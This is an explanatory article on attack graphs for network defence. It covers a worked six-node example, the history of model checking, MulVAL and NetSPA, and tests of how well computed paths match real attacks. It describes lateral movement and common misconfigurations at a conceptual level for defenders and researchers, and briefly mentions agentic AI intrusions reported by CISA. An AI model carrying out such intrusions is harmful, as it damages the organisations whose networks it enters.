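# Attack graphs and automated search for routes around known network defences

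## Networks, security controls and attack paths

An attack graph is a map of the ways an intruder could move through a computer network. Each node is something the intruder can control or know, such as a server, an account or a password, and each edge is a step from one node to another. An attack path is a chain of steps from the intruder's starting point to the target. Security researchers began to draw attack graphs in the 1990s, and software now builds them for networks with many thousands of accounts. Defenders search them for routes they did not mean to leave open. Intruders can run the same search, and since 2023 language-model agents have been able to as well. These agents are language models that run tools in a loop, read the results and choose the next step.

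Administrators set most of a network's protections in advance, such as rules about which machines may connect to which. These fixed controls work the same way on every attempt, so an intruder can plan around them. Responsive defences are people or software that notice an intrusion and act against it while it is under way, so an intruder cannot plan around them in the same way.

### Accounts, flaws and misconfigurations

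A company network consists of machines and accounts. The machines are staff computers and the servers that hold shared data or run shared programs. An account is an identity that a person or program uses to log in, and its permissions determine what it can read, change or run. Programs that run unattended, such as the nightly backup, log in through service accounts. An administrator account has full control of the machine it belongs to. Most companies manage their machines and accounts through Active Directory, a Microsoft system that runs on servers called domain controllers. Anyone who controls a domain controller or a domain administrator's account controls every account and machine in that domain, so intruders usually try to gain control of one or the other.

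An intruder who takes over a machine can often take over the accounts that have used it. This is because the machine stores passwords, or temporary stand-ins for them, so that people need not type them every few minutes and programs can log in overnight. Microsoft's 2015 essay *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, by John Lambert, gives an example. Bob administers a domain controller from his workstation. Anyone else with administrator rights on that workstation can get Bob's credentials and use them to reach the domain controller. Those other administrators also log in to further machines, and an intruder on any of those machines has a path to the domain controller. An inventory that listed the domain controller as well protected would not show these paths.

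Intruders exploit both software flaws and misconfigurations. A software flaw is a mistake in a program's code, which the maker repairs by issuing a patch. A misconfiguration is a setting or permission that gives more access than its owner intended, even though the code works as designed. Makers announce flaws publicly when they patch them, but a misconfiguration is usually specific to one company, so anyone searching for a route has to look for it.

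Data breaches now most often begin with an intruder exploiting a flaw. In the 2026 edition of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of breaches, 31% began this way, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. The edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that stolen credentials ranked first in all earlier editions.

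Those figures concern entry. Inside a network, misconfigurations do much of the work. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency published a list in 2023 of the ten commonest that their teams had met; CISA's assessors alone had examined more than 1,000 networks or parts of networks. The list includes default passwords, accounts with more privileges than their users need, and missing barriers between parts of a network. (It also counts poor patching, which belongs with software flaws in the sense used here.)

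The first machine or account an intruder controls inside a network is the foothold. Moving from there to other machines and accounts is called lateral movement. As they move, intruders try to gain higher privileges, ideally an administrator's. The whole sequence can be quick. In one test that CISA and the NSA describe, a team sent a phishing email, which tricks its reader into running a program or giving up a password. The person who fell for it happened to have administrative permissions, and the team controlled the entire domain in under a business day.

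### The main fixed controls

A firewall passes or drops network traffic according to rules about which machines may connect and for what purpose. Administrators also divide networks into zones with firewalls between them, so that a web server facing the internet is separated from the payroll system. Patching removes known flaws. Permissions limit what each account can do after login. Endpoint protection is software on each machine that blocks or reports suspicious activity. It is partly fixed and partly responsive, because it blocks according to preset rules, but its reports have no effect until a person or another program acts on them.

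These controls have tended to be strongest at the outer edge. Grooten (2018), in *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement*, observed that firewalls and email filters keep most attacks out, but that many networks look like open-plan offices on the inside. Later inspections support this, at least for the organisations inspected. In 2025 CISA and the US Coast Guard reported on an infrastructure operator where an ordinary staff account on an office computer could connect directly to the zone that held industrial control systems. The operator had separate zones on paper, but the restrictions between them did not work. CISA concluded in *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, an account of a test attack on another operator, that the organisation had relied too heavily on endpoint protection and had too little protection in the network itself.

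### A network of six nodes

The examples below use a small invented network with six nodes: the outside world (O), a web server (W), a staff computer (P), a database (D), a backup server (B) and a domain controller (C). The intruder starts at O and wants to reach C. The network is drawn as a directed graph, which has one-way edges. Edges need a direction because control of one machine may give access to another without the reverse being true. Each edge also has a probability that an intruder who tries that step will succeed.

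| Edge | Chance | Everyday cause |
|---|---|---|
| O→W | 0.5 | The company has not yet patched a known flaw in the web server's software |
| W→D | 0.8 | The website logs in to the database with a password that sits in a settings file |
| D→B | 0.9 | One service account runs both the database and the backups, with administrator rights on both machines |
| O→P | 0.6 | A member of staff falls for a phishing email |
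| P→B | 0.7 | Technicians gave staff computers and the backup server the same administrator password |
| B→C | 0.9 | The backup server holds an account with full access to the domain controller, so that it can copy and restore it |

None of these causes is unusual. The operator that CISA and the Coast Guard inspected had administrator accounts with identical, non-expiring passwords on many machines, and stored the passwords in readable scripts. The problem affected only workstations there, so P→B extends the finding to one server. For B→C, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five partner agencies place backup servers in the same top tier as domain controllers in their Active Directory guidance. They advise that nothing in a lower tier should be able to control anything in the top one. A company that followed this advice would have neither P→B nor D→B.

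A firewall blocks the direct connections W→C and P→C. Suppose it does so perfectly. Two attack paths remain:

- O→W→D→B→C
- O→P→B→C

Neither path breaks a firewall rule. The company needs every internal connection they use, since the website must reach its database and the backup server must reach the machines it backs up. The firewall's designer considered the web server, the staff computer and the domain controller, but the paths depend on the systems between them.

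A real network can have the same structure with one route blocked. CISA (2024) described a test on a US federal agency in which its red team, a group of testers who imitate real attackers, got in through both an unpatched web server and phishing. The team lacked the credentials to continue along the web server route, but the phishing route let it compromise the whole domain.

The path through the staff computer is the shortest, with three steps against four, and the most likely to succeed. If the steps are independent, their chances multiply: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378 for the path through P, and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324 for the path through W. Standard shortest-path methods add lengths instead of multiplying chances, so software gives each edge the length −ln(*p*), where *p* is its chance of success. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances, so the path with the smallest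 total is the most likely to succeed. Here the totals are 0.97 through P and 1.13 through W. Six nodes don't require this method, but the same calculation finds the most likely path among thousands of nodes without listing every path.

An intruder who can try both routes does better than either figure. The chance of reaching B is 0.36 through the database and 0.42 through the staff computer, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.64 × 0.58), or about 0.63. The last step brings the total to about 0.57. (Combining 0.324 and 0.378 directly would overstate it slightly, because both paths need the same final step.)

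A cut is a set of edges whose removal leaves no path from start to target. O→W and O→P together form a cut, but removing them requires the company to patch everything and to stop its staff from ever falling for a phishing email. B→C alone is also a cut. It is a choke point, an edge or node that many attack paths pass through, so a defender who could guard only one edge would consider it first.

Formal definitions of an attack graph have the same parts as the example. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) defines one as a set of states, a relation that fixes which state can follow which, a set of initial states (here only O) and a set of success states (here only C). The chances are an addition to this definition and the weakest part of the construction. Those in the example are made up, but published work often takes them from the Common Vulnerability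 Scoring System, a standard rating of how serious a flaw is. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015), for instance, uses an example with chances of 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 that come from such scores. A severity rating doesn't measure how often attempts succeed, so any total computed from it has the same limitation.

### Whether a path exists, what it costs, and whether anyone can finish it

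Three questions about an attack path are easy to confuse: whether it exists, what resources an intruder needs to find it, and whether the intruder can complete it before defenders step in. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Whether an attack path exists depends only on the network, so the six-node network has two paths to the domain controller even if nobody looks for them. The time, money and failed attempts needed to find them also depend on the searcher and what the searcher already knows. Whether an attacker completes a path depends on the defenders as well.

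Two tests that CISA published in August 2026 show that an attack path can exist without an attacker being able to complete it. CISA's red team attacked two organisations that had asked for the test, one in government services and one in the water sector. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that at the government organisation the team took over several workstations by phishing, then moved on to the domain, business systems and cloud services. Endpoint protection raised alerts throughout, but the security staff did not act on them, partly because thousands of false alarms buried the real ones. At the water organisation, three employees clicked on a malicious link, but the security staff ended the attack from outside by cutting the three workstations off the network after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

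The red team then tested what would have happened if nobody had noticed the intrusion. In this "assume breach" test, the organisation's own IT staff gave the team a machine with the access it would have had, and from there it took control of the whole domain. According to eWEEK's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the route used the readable password of a service account with excessive permissions, much like the edge D→B, and CISA found no previously unknown software flaw at either organisation. Both networks therefore contained a complete path, but the red team completed it without the staff's help in only one. This shows that a quick reaction can protect a network with open paths, though two volunteer organisations are too few to show how often that happens.

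The example's arithmetic leaves this out. It assumes that an intruder who has gained a machine keeps it, which *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* states as a principle of one common kind of attack graph. The assumption fails if staff disconnect a compromised workstation after ten minutes. Suppose that at every step defenders have a one-in-five chance of noticing the intruder and ending the intrusion before the step is finished. The graph keeps all its edges, but the chance of completing the path through the staff computer falls from 0.378 to about 0.19, and the chance of completing the longer path through the web server falls from 0.324 to about 0.13.

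Speed matters to both attackers and defenders, and AI has made it a greater concern. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported on December 3 that CISA had found agentic AI intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and was urging organisations to contain them faster and tighten access controls.

### How much of the layout an intruder knows

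A known layout makes a path cheaper to find. It does not create one, and knowledge comes in degrees.

An intruder may know the full layout, like a tester who is given the network's plans or an insider who helped build it. Finding the best path then requires only computation, which for the table above means a few multiplications. Lambert argued in Microsoft's essay that defenders should have the advantage here, since a network's owner can have complete information about it, while an intruder must study it piece by piece. He added that defenders often waste this advantage by working from outdated diagrams, while intruders study the network as it actually is.

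An intruder may instead be able to read the layout from inside the network. In Active Directory, the standard case, any ordinary account can look up a great deal about the other accounts, machines and permissions. ASD and its partners write that intruders commonly collect this information soon after they get in, and that they sometimes come to understand the directory better than the organisation does. Tools such as BloodHound turn the collected data into a graph and search it. In the example, an intruder at P might learn from the directory that one service account has rights on both D and B. The directory would not contain the password in the web server's settings file, or show that technicians had reused an administrator password on the backup server.

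An intruder has to probe for whatever they can't obtain in advance or read, by trying a connection or a login and seeing what happens. CISA and the Coast Guard, for example, learned that the industrial control zone was open when they attempted a connection from an office computer. Blind probing is slow because the number of possible one-way connections grows quickly, from 30 among six nodes to 999,000 among 1,000 machines. A failed attempt can also leave a trace in a log or set off an alert, which gives defenders more chances to notice the intruder. If a control never changes, though, each result stays valid, so an intruder at P who finds the way to C blocked need not try it again and can try B next.

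## Computing every attack path: from model checking to logical attack graphs, 1994–2006

Red teams used to draw attack graphs by hand, and these could fill a whiteboard from floor to ceiling. Sheyner and Wing's *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* reproduces one such graph from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. In *Minimization and Reliability Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) judged hand drawing impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Software could draw larger graphs, but the first programs that tried to include every attack path produced unmanageable ones for networks of about ten machines. It took researchers until about 2005 to handle company-sized networks, and most of the gain came from changing what a node represents.

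### Privilege graphs and the cheapest paths

Marc Dacier proposed one of the earliest forms of attack graph, the privilege graph, in a doctoral thesis at Toulouse in 1994. Each node is a set of privileges that a user can hold, and each edge is a weakness through which someone with one set can obtain another. Dacier, Yves Deswarte and Mohamed Kaâniche used such graphs to estimate the average effort an intruder would need to reach a target. They assumed that the intruder does not know the layout, so the calculation has to cover every order in which the intruder might try attacks, which takes a lot of computation. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) describes a trial by Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche that followed a single Unix machine for 21 months. The trial covered only 13 vulnerabilities, but the software still sometimes could not build the graph.

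Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, proposed a cheaper calculation in 1998. Instead of averaging over everything an uninformed intruder might try, they looked for the paths that an intruder who knew the layout would prefer. Their system needs three inputs:

- attack templates, which describe known attacks step by step, with the conditions for each step
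- a configuration file, which lists the machines, their software and the connections between them
- an attacker profile, which records what the intruder starts with, such as tools, money or physical access to a machine

The software can then work backwards from the target. In their example, the intruder wants an ordinary user's access to a machine M, and two templates end in that kind of access. One requires the intruder to be physically at M, which the profile rules out. The other requires access to the same user's account on a machine that M trusts, and M trusts machines A and B. The software repeats the search for A and B and finds that the profile gives the intruder physical access to B. Combining the two templates produces a path from B to M that neither contains on its own.

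Each edge has a chance of success, a cost or a time. Standard shortest-path methods find the best path, with chances of success converted to logarithms as in the six-node network. Phillips and Swiler expected the estimates to be too rough to justify considering only one path, so they recommended keeping every path within a chosen margin of the best. The two paths in the six-node network have totals of 0.97 and 1.13, so a 20% margin keeps both. They share the choke point B→C.

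This was still a proposal, and Phillips and Swiler had not yet built a graph of realistic size, even from 10 or 20 templates. They warned that the templates and the configuration file would be very valuable to an attacker who obtained them.

### Asking a model checker for every attack

A model checker is a program that tests whether a statement holds in every state a system can reach. Engineers use it to look for design faults in chips and communication protocols. If the statement is false, the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to a violation. A group around Oleg Sheyner and Jeannette Wing at Carnegie Mellon University applied model checking to networks. They had the checker test the statement that the intruder never controls the target, so every counterexample was an attack.

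The group described the method in a 2002 paper, *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, which Longstaff and Wing (2004), in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*, reprint. It works as follows:

1. The user describes the network as a list of facts: which programs each machine runs, which flaws they have, which machines can connect to which, and what privileges the intruder holds on each. One complete set of values for all these facts is a state.
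2. The user describes each kind of attack step by its preconditions and its effects. A step that the intruder can take in one state leads to another state.
3. The user writes down the security property. The notation is AG(¬unsafe), where AG means "in every state of every possible run", ¬ means "not", and "unsafe" might mean that the intruder has administrator rights on the target.
4. The checker finds all the states that the intruder can reach from the start and from which an unsafe state is still reachable.
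5. The program keeps those states and the steps between them, and discards everything else. What remains is the attack graph.

Each node in this graph represents the state of the whole network at one moment, including everything the intruder holds. An ordinary model checker stops at the first counterexample, and Ritchey and Ammann had already used one to find single attacks. The Carnegie Mellon group modified the model checker NuSMV to return every counterexample.

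Jha and colleagues proved that the resulting graph is exhaustive and succinct. "Exhaustive" means that a sequence of steps violates the property if and only if it appears in the graph as an attack. "Succinct" means that every state and step in the graph belongs to at least one attack. Both proofs concern the model, so an exhaustive graph can still miss a real path if the user leaves a firewall exception out of the model or the library lacks a kind of attack step.

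The test network had two machines behind a firewall, one of which ran a database. A sensor watched traffic between these machines and the outside world, and recognised only some kinds of attack. The property to be checked was that the intruder never controls the database machine without setting off the alarm. The checker found this to be false, and its graph contained several silent attacks. In these, the intruder took over the other machine first and attacked the database machine from there, because the sensor did not cover traffic between the two. The model included the sensor's position and blind spots, so the search handled the sensor like any other fixed control.

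When Jha and colleagues added two machines and four kinds of attack step, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Lippmann and Ingols give running times for the method: about 5 seconds for a network of four machines, but two hours for one with five machines and eight vulnerabilities. (That is the figure in their table. Their text has three hours.)

The method was still useful on small networks. Sheyner and Wing ran their toolkit on a test network of five machines plus the intruder's. With the firewalls off, it found 20 attack paths to the target. They then blocked outside traffic to a vulnerable chat program on the target and ran the toolkit again. Two paths remained, because the intruder could first take over a web server that could still reach the program. A second rule, which blocked the web server's access to the program, eliminated both. Sheyner and Wing also expected sophisticated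 intruders to start using attack graph generators.

### Why the graphs exploded

Listing every snapshot can become impractical in large networks because the number of snapshots can double with each added machine. In the six-node network, the intruder either controls or does not control each of the five machines other than the outside world, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Only 14 can occur, since the intruder cannot, for example, hold the database without first taking the web server. A hundred machines give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A computer that listed a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Firewalls rule out many combinations in a real network, but if many vulnerable machines can all connect to one another, most combinations are possible.

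An administrator learns nothing new from most of these states. The six-node network has two attack paths, but an intruder can reach the domain controller by taking machines in 12 different orders. Some orders differ only in whether the web server or the staff computer is taken first. Others include machines that the intruder didn't need.

Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) met this problem when they tried Sheyner's toolkit for *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*. For a network of 10 machines with five vulnerabilities each, the toolkit took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. One reason they gave was that the graph contained duplicate paths that differed only in the order of independent steps. This running time is not comparable with the two hours above, since the networks differed and the tests were years apart, but in both cases a small network strained the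 method.

Programs that drew every path separately did no better. In *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs*, Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues (2005) calculated that such a graph grows factorially with the number of machines on a network without internal barriers. Ten machines give more than three million nodes, and an eleventh multiplies that by about ten. In a March 2005 review, Lippmann and Ingols found no system that had analysed a network of more than 20 machines.

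### An intruder who never loses anything

Paul Ammann, Duminda Wijesekera and Saket Kaushik had proposed a solution in 2002. They assumed monotonicity, which means roughly that no step the intruder takes interferes with another. Sheyner and Wing state the assumption in two parts. First, once an attack step has made a fact true, nothing can make it false again. Second, no step may require a fact to be false. The arithmetic for the six-node network relied on the first part, because it was based on the intruder keeping every machine gained.

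Under this assumption an extra machine can never hurt the intruder, so the order of steps doesn't matter. Instead of examining combinations, a program can keep one list of what the intruder could have and add to it until there is nothing left to add. For the six-node network the list starts with O. The first round adds W and P, the second adds D and B, and the third adds C. A fourth round adds nothing, so the program stops. It has made five additions, whereas the model checker would have to consider 14 states. With a hundred machines it makes at most a hundred additions instead of considering up to 10³⁰ states. If the program also records what made each addition possible, those records are the edges of an attack graph.

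If the assumption holds, the method gives the same answer as before about whether the intruder can reach the target. Early versions were still slow. According to Lippmann and Ingols, computing time grew as the sixth power of the number of machines, and Ammann's group expected to handle tens or hundreds of machines. Ou and colleagues considered this growth rate a very cautious upper bound, but could find no published timings for large networks.

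### One derivation in MulVAL

Ou and colleagues obtained a much lower bound with MulVAL, a program that treats the search as logical deduction. Its input is a set of facts about the network, which come from scanners and configuration files. Its rules state what an intruder can do when certain facts hold. Both are in Datalog, a simple logic language. One rule, slightly shortened, reads:

`netAccess(A, H2, S) :- execCode(A, H1), hacl(H1, H2, S)`

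The symbol `:-` means "if". Under this rule, attacker A can contact service S on machine H2 if A can run programs on machine H1 and the network lets H1 connect to S on H2. A, S, H1 and H2 are variables, so the rule covers every pair of machines.

The first part of the path through the web server in the six-node network takes four deductions. The first three use rules from MulVAL. The fourth uses a rule added for this example, because the step from W to D uses a stored password.

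| | Conclusion | What it rests on | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intruder can contact the website on W | The intruder is at O; the firewall lets O connect to W | Direct network access |
| 2 | The intruder can run programs on W | Conclusion 1; W runs the website's software; that software has a flaw that gives remote control | Remote exploit |
| 3 | The intruder can contact the database on D | Conclusion 2; the firewall lets W connect to D | Multi-hop access |
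| 4 | The intruder controls D | Conclusions 2 and 3; W stores a password that D accepts | Stored password |

Ou and colleagues turn such deductions into what they call a logical attack graph, with one node for each fact and one for each use of a rule. Unlike a graph of states, which shows how an attack unfolds, it shows why the attack can happen. A rule node holds only if all the facts it rests on hold, so row 4 fails if the password in the settings file no longer works. A conclusion needs only one rule node to support it, so control of the backup server B can follow either from D through the shared service account or from P through the shared administrator password. Control of B, and everything that follows from it, appears only once in the graph, however many ways lead to B.

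Their example includes such a misconfiguration. An intruder on a web server can alter files on a file server, either through a flaw in the file server's software or because the sharing settings let the web server write there. An employee's workstation runs programs from that file server, so the intruder can reach the workstation too. Patching the flaw would leave the route through the sharing settings open.

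The graph grows no faster than *N*², where *N* is the number of machines in the network. The rule printed above can apply in more ways than any other MulVAL rule, because it mentions two machines, H1 and H2, and each can be any machine in the network. That gives *N*² pairs, which is 10,000 for a hundred machines and a million for a thousand. The number of services also matters, but it does not grow with the number of machines. Each successful use of a rule adds one rule node and a limited number of edges, so the same bound holds for the whole graph. The added rule for stored passwords also mentions only two machines, so it leaves the bound unchanged.

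A compact graph can still contain an enormous number of paths. An earlier version of MulVAL printed attack paths one by one, and their number exploded on a real network of only 20 machines. The improvement therefore depends on leaving the paths in the graph and running later calculations, such as a shortest-path search, directly on it.

Ou and colleagues tested MulVAL on simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines, using a desktop computer with 1 GB of memory. In the hardest case, where every machine could connect to every other, computing time grew somewhat faster than the square of the number of machines but slower than the cube, and the largest networks nearly filled the memory. They also compared MulVAL with Sheyner's toolkit on equivalent input. The toolkit ran on a weaker computer, so the running times were not directly comparable, but the weaker computer does not explain why the toolkit's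 running time grew exponentially. These tests measured only speed. Researchers later tested whether the rules describe what works on a real network.

### NetSPA's trials on real networks

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had meanwhile applied attack graphs to real networks with a tool called NetSPA. It imports vulnerability scan results and firewall configuration files, so an administrator has to enter only the general layout by hand. Like MulVAL, it assumes that no attack spoils the conditions for a later one. It also makes the worst-case assumption that an intruder exploits every flaw they can reach over the network. Lippmann and colleagues chose this assumption because details on exploiting each flaw were hard to collect and attackers seemed able to exploit flaws quickly. They cite a study of the first half of 2004 in which about 70% of newly announced vulnerabilities were easy to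 exploit.

A large part of the work was finding out which machines can connect to which. Firewalls can have thousands of rules, and a scan from one address tests only a few of them. NetSPA reads the rules instead and groups machines that the rules treat alike. In an example with two zones of 200 machines each, grouping could cut the table of connections from 160,000 entries to 800.

Firewalls caused a second difficulty, because NetSPA's preferred graph repeats everything behind a firewall for each machine through which the intruder might enter. It needs this repetition to show correctly what happens when an administrator patches any combination of flaws. In one worst-case design, 12 machines behind two firewalls produced a graph of 120 nodes. Lippmann and colleagues reduced it to five by merging machines that the intruder could compromise from the same places and to the same degree, but the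 merged graph can no longer show the effect of patching a single machine within a group.

The field trials covered three networks with between 200 and 3,400 computers, one at a military site and two at the laboratory. Each analysis took a few minutes. The scans typically reported vulnerabilities on hundreds of computers. Where firewall data was available, NetSPA usually reduced these to fewer than ten stepping-stone machines, through which an outsider could get past the firewall and reach the rest. Staff inspected these by hand and found incorrect firewall rules, servers that needed patches, and some false alarms from the scanners. Afterwards they had either closed the network to outside attack or established that it was already closed.

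These are good results for a defender with limited time, because a few machines behind or on the edge of the firewall mattered far more than the hundreds of others on the list. They are weaker evidence about what an intruder could have done, because nobody tested the routes and agreements with the host organisations prevented publication of the details. "Closed" also applies only to routes that appear in scans and firewall files. In the six-node network, a scan would report the flaw in the web server, and the firewall's configuration would show that outsiders can reach it. The other five edges depend on a phishing email, passwords and account permissions, which neither source records. NetSPA's graph would probably have ended at W and missed both paths to the domain controller.

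To show a longer route, Lippmann and colleagues simulated a company with 3,000 machines at three sites. The firewalls let an outsider attack only two machines directly, both in the first site's outer zone. An encrypted tunnel, of the kind companies use to join offices over the internet, linked the first site to the second, and another linked the second to the third. NetSPA needed about an hour to produce a graph that contained a seven-step route to a machine in the third site's outer zone:

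- from one of the two exposed machines to an ordinary machine inside the first site
- from there to the machine that used the first tunnel, and through the tunnel into the second site
- on to the machine that used the second tunnel, and through that tunnel into the third site and its outer zone

The outsider could not connect directly to the last machine, and each connection on the way was one that the company's rules allowed. NetSPA's first recommendation was to patch the two exposed machines. (How to choose the smallest sufficient set of countermeasures is a harder problem.)

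Other simulations tested how well the method scaled. A simple network of about 10,000 machines took around ten minutes, and one of 40,085 took just over an hour and a half. Building the graph took only about five minutes of that, and most of the rest went on working out connections and recommendations. Complicated firewalls added more time than extra machines did. With 2,000 address-specific rules instead of 50, a network of 10,000 machines took nearly three hours. So by the end of 2005, company networks were no longer too large to search completely, at least for the kinds of step that the tools could represent.

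### What monotonicity leaves out

Some attack steps disable services or computers. In one of Sheyner and Wing's examples, an attack on a web server gives the intruder control of the machine but stops the web service. If a later step needed that service, the intruder would have to reorder the steps or fail. A monotonic program assumes that the service is still running, so it can list paths that do not work. It can also miss attacks that need something to be switched off. Phillips and Swiler mention an intruder who disables a computer to take over a session it had open. A rule language without "not" cannot state directly that the computer must be down.

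Ou and colleagues reply that almost every attack is caused by the network's configuration, even if some of its steps are not monotonic. A rule can encode that cause and omit the details, and they had not found a case where this became a problem. The argument is convincing for fixed controls, because an administrator will usually restart a stopped service and a patient intruder can wait for that.

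The monotonicity assumption is less convincing when defenders respond, because a monotonic graph cannot represent disconnecting a workstation or changing a password. The graph for the water organisation in CISA's 2026 tests would be the same even if its staff had not cut off the red team.

Model checking could represent such reactions in principle, because a state can lose facts as well as gain them. Sheyner and Wing's general definition includes a defender who can act. In their network models, however, the defender could only raise an alarm, and they listed steps to hinder an attack in progress among the complications they left out. Including such steps would have increased the number of states, which was already the method's main problem.

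NetSPA had further gaps that monotonicity does not explain. It could not follow an intruder who loosened a firewall's rules along the way, or who found passwords on one machine for others which that machine could not reach. Such steps are monotonic, because they only add to what the intruder can do. NetSPA could not handle them because its method of keeping graphs small relied on each attack having the same effect whenever it happened.

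Some researchers still generate full state graphs because these give the most detailed picture. In *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, Li and Hale (2025) divided the work among several computers in a university cluster. Their test network had 150 computers, 30 of which had an exploitable vulnerability. The graph had 5,859,375 states and 56,640,625 edges, and took up 13.5 GB. Two of the cluster's computers generated it in 137 seconds, spending about half of that time merging their results. Using three or four computers took longer because there was more to send and merge, but it relieved the pressure on memory.

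Doubling a cluster's memory makes room for only one more machine that an intruder can compromise independently of the others, because each such machine doubles the number of states. By the reasoning behind MulVAL's bound, a logical attack graph of the same 150 computers would cover at most 22,500 pairs.

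## How well computed paths match real networks

By 2006, programs could compute every route through a company network that their rules and data allowed, but attackers might not be able to use those routes, and might have others. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared the output of one such program, MulVAL, with recorded attacks. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before with any attack graph tool. The attackers took over a larger share of the machines that MulVAL had classified as safe than of those it had classified as at risk.

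### A test against human attackers

The attacks took place over two days in November 2012 on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising or testing attacks and defences. Sommestad and Sandström monitored 199 virtual machines in eight fictitious organisations. The machines ran ordinary office and server software, much of it years out of date so that the attackers could find vulnerabilities. Scripts simulated the staff by clicking every link and opening every attachment they received.

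Two teams attacked, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces. They used only publicly available tools and had to find secret keys without knowing which machines held them. They logged 134 attempts to break in and gained full control of 40 machines.

MulVAL took the network layout and firewall rules from the range's configuration files, so that part of its input was reliable. The list of flaws came from Nexpose, a commercial vulnerability scanner. MulVAL used these inputs to compute whether an outsider could gain full control of each machine. The resulting graph contained 495,360 attack paths.

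| MulVAL's verdict on full control | Attackers succeeded | Attackers did not | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible (80 machines) | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible (119 machines) | 34 | 85 | 29% |

Eighty machines picked at random would have included about 16 of the 40 that fell. MulVAL's 80 included six.

Sommestad and Sandström traced the 34 missed machines to two causes. For all 34, Nexpose had failed to report the flaw that the attackers used. One old Windows flaw that it overlooked accounted for 24 of the compromised machines. When Sommestad and Sandström added the overlooked flaws by hand, MulVAL still missed 27 of the 34, because its rules treated an attack over the network as giving only an ordinary user's access, while these flaws give full control at once. With both corrections, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks, or all but one (the paper gives both figures).

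The 74 machines that MulVAL predicted would be compromised, but were not, are harder to interpret. Two days without a successful attack do not prove that a machine is safe, and the teams rarely tried the reliable exploits on MulVAL's paths. They more often guessed passwords, sent malicious attachments or attacked web applications.

Sommestad and Sandström respond to the objection that this was really a test of the scanner. They argue that attack graphs have always been promoted as running automatically on scanner output, so the scanner is part of the product, and that better scans alone would not have produced a good result. They also cite earlier work in which scanners found only about half of the flaws in a network. The test covered one tool, one scanner and two teams on unusually weak machines, and they ask readers to treat the result with caution.

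### False paths and missing paths

A false path appears in the graph but fails in practice because at least one of its steps does not work. The graph can also omit a path that works, called a missing path, because the scanner did not report a step or the rules cannot express it. A false path leads to an unnecessary repair by the defender or a failed attempt by an intruder. A missing path is worse for the defender, who has no reason to repair anything on it. The 34 machines above were reached by missing paths, while an unknown share of the 74 had only false paths leading to them.

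False paths arise when a program treats every machine with a given flaw alike. *HAVE* (2026) describes software that corrects for the protections on each machine. One such protection is the stack canary, a value in memory that a program checks to detect whether an attacker has overwritten it. *HAVE* rates canaries strong against one class of memory flaw and useless against another, so a canary can make one edge in the graph false without affecting another.

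The choice of which flaws to include also changes the graph greatly. For one standard data set, *SoK* (2026) built a graph from all known flaws and got 11,842 paths. A graph limited to flaws described by an intrusion detection system's rules had 360. The paths missing from the smaller graph may still be real, since an intruder may be able to exploit a flaw that has no detection rule.

Newer scanners have not removed either kind of error. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) fed the output of three current scanners into MulVAL and had language models write extra rules for web attacks. They tested this setup on 54 web hacking exercises with known solutions. Every exercise produced a graph in which the attacker succeeds, but in 24 of them no path contained any of the flaws that the solution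 uses. On average, 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to the solution. Some of those paths may still work, because Stevanovic and Wachter compared them with the solutions but did not try them out. They could not yet say how much of the error came from the scanners, the translation of scanner output into facts, or the rules.

How much the rules leave out is easier to measure. Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, collected the rules that researchers had published for MulVAL since 2005. They compared them with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that intruders have used, in its 2020–21 versions. The rules could express 42 of 205 entries:

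| Purpose of the technique | Entries | Expressed in rules |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 9 | 5 |
| Stealing credentials | 14 | 7 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 12 | 4 |
| Lateral movement | 9 | 3 |
| Avoiding detection | 37 | 3 |
| Reconnaissance | 10 | 0 |
| Controlling compromised machines remotely | 16 | 0 |

The table leaves out seven purposes. A gap need not produce a missing path; reconnaissance, for instance, tells an intruder about the network without giving control of anything in it. The gap in lateral movement matters more, because those techniques are the edges between machines. Tayouri and colleagues found that the covered entries are the more popular ones and account for 34% of the recorded uses by known groups. But they counted an entry as covered if the rules expressed even one way of carrying it out. They concluded that MulVAL "cannot be considered a reliable risk assessment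 tool yet".

### Chances on the edges

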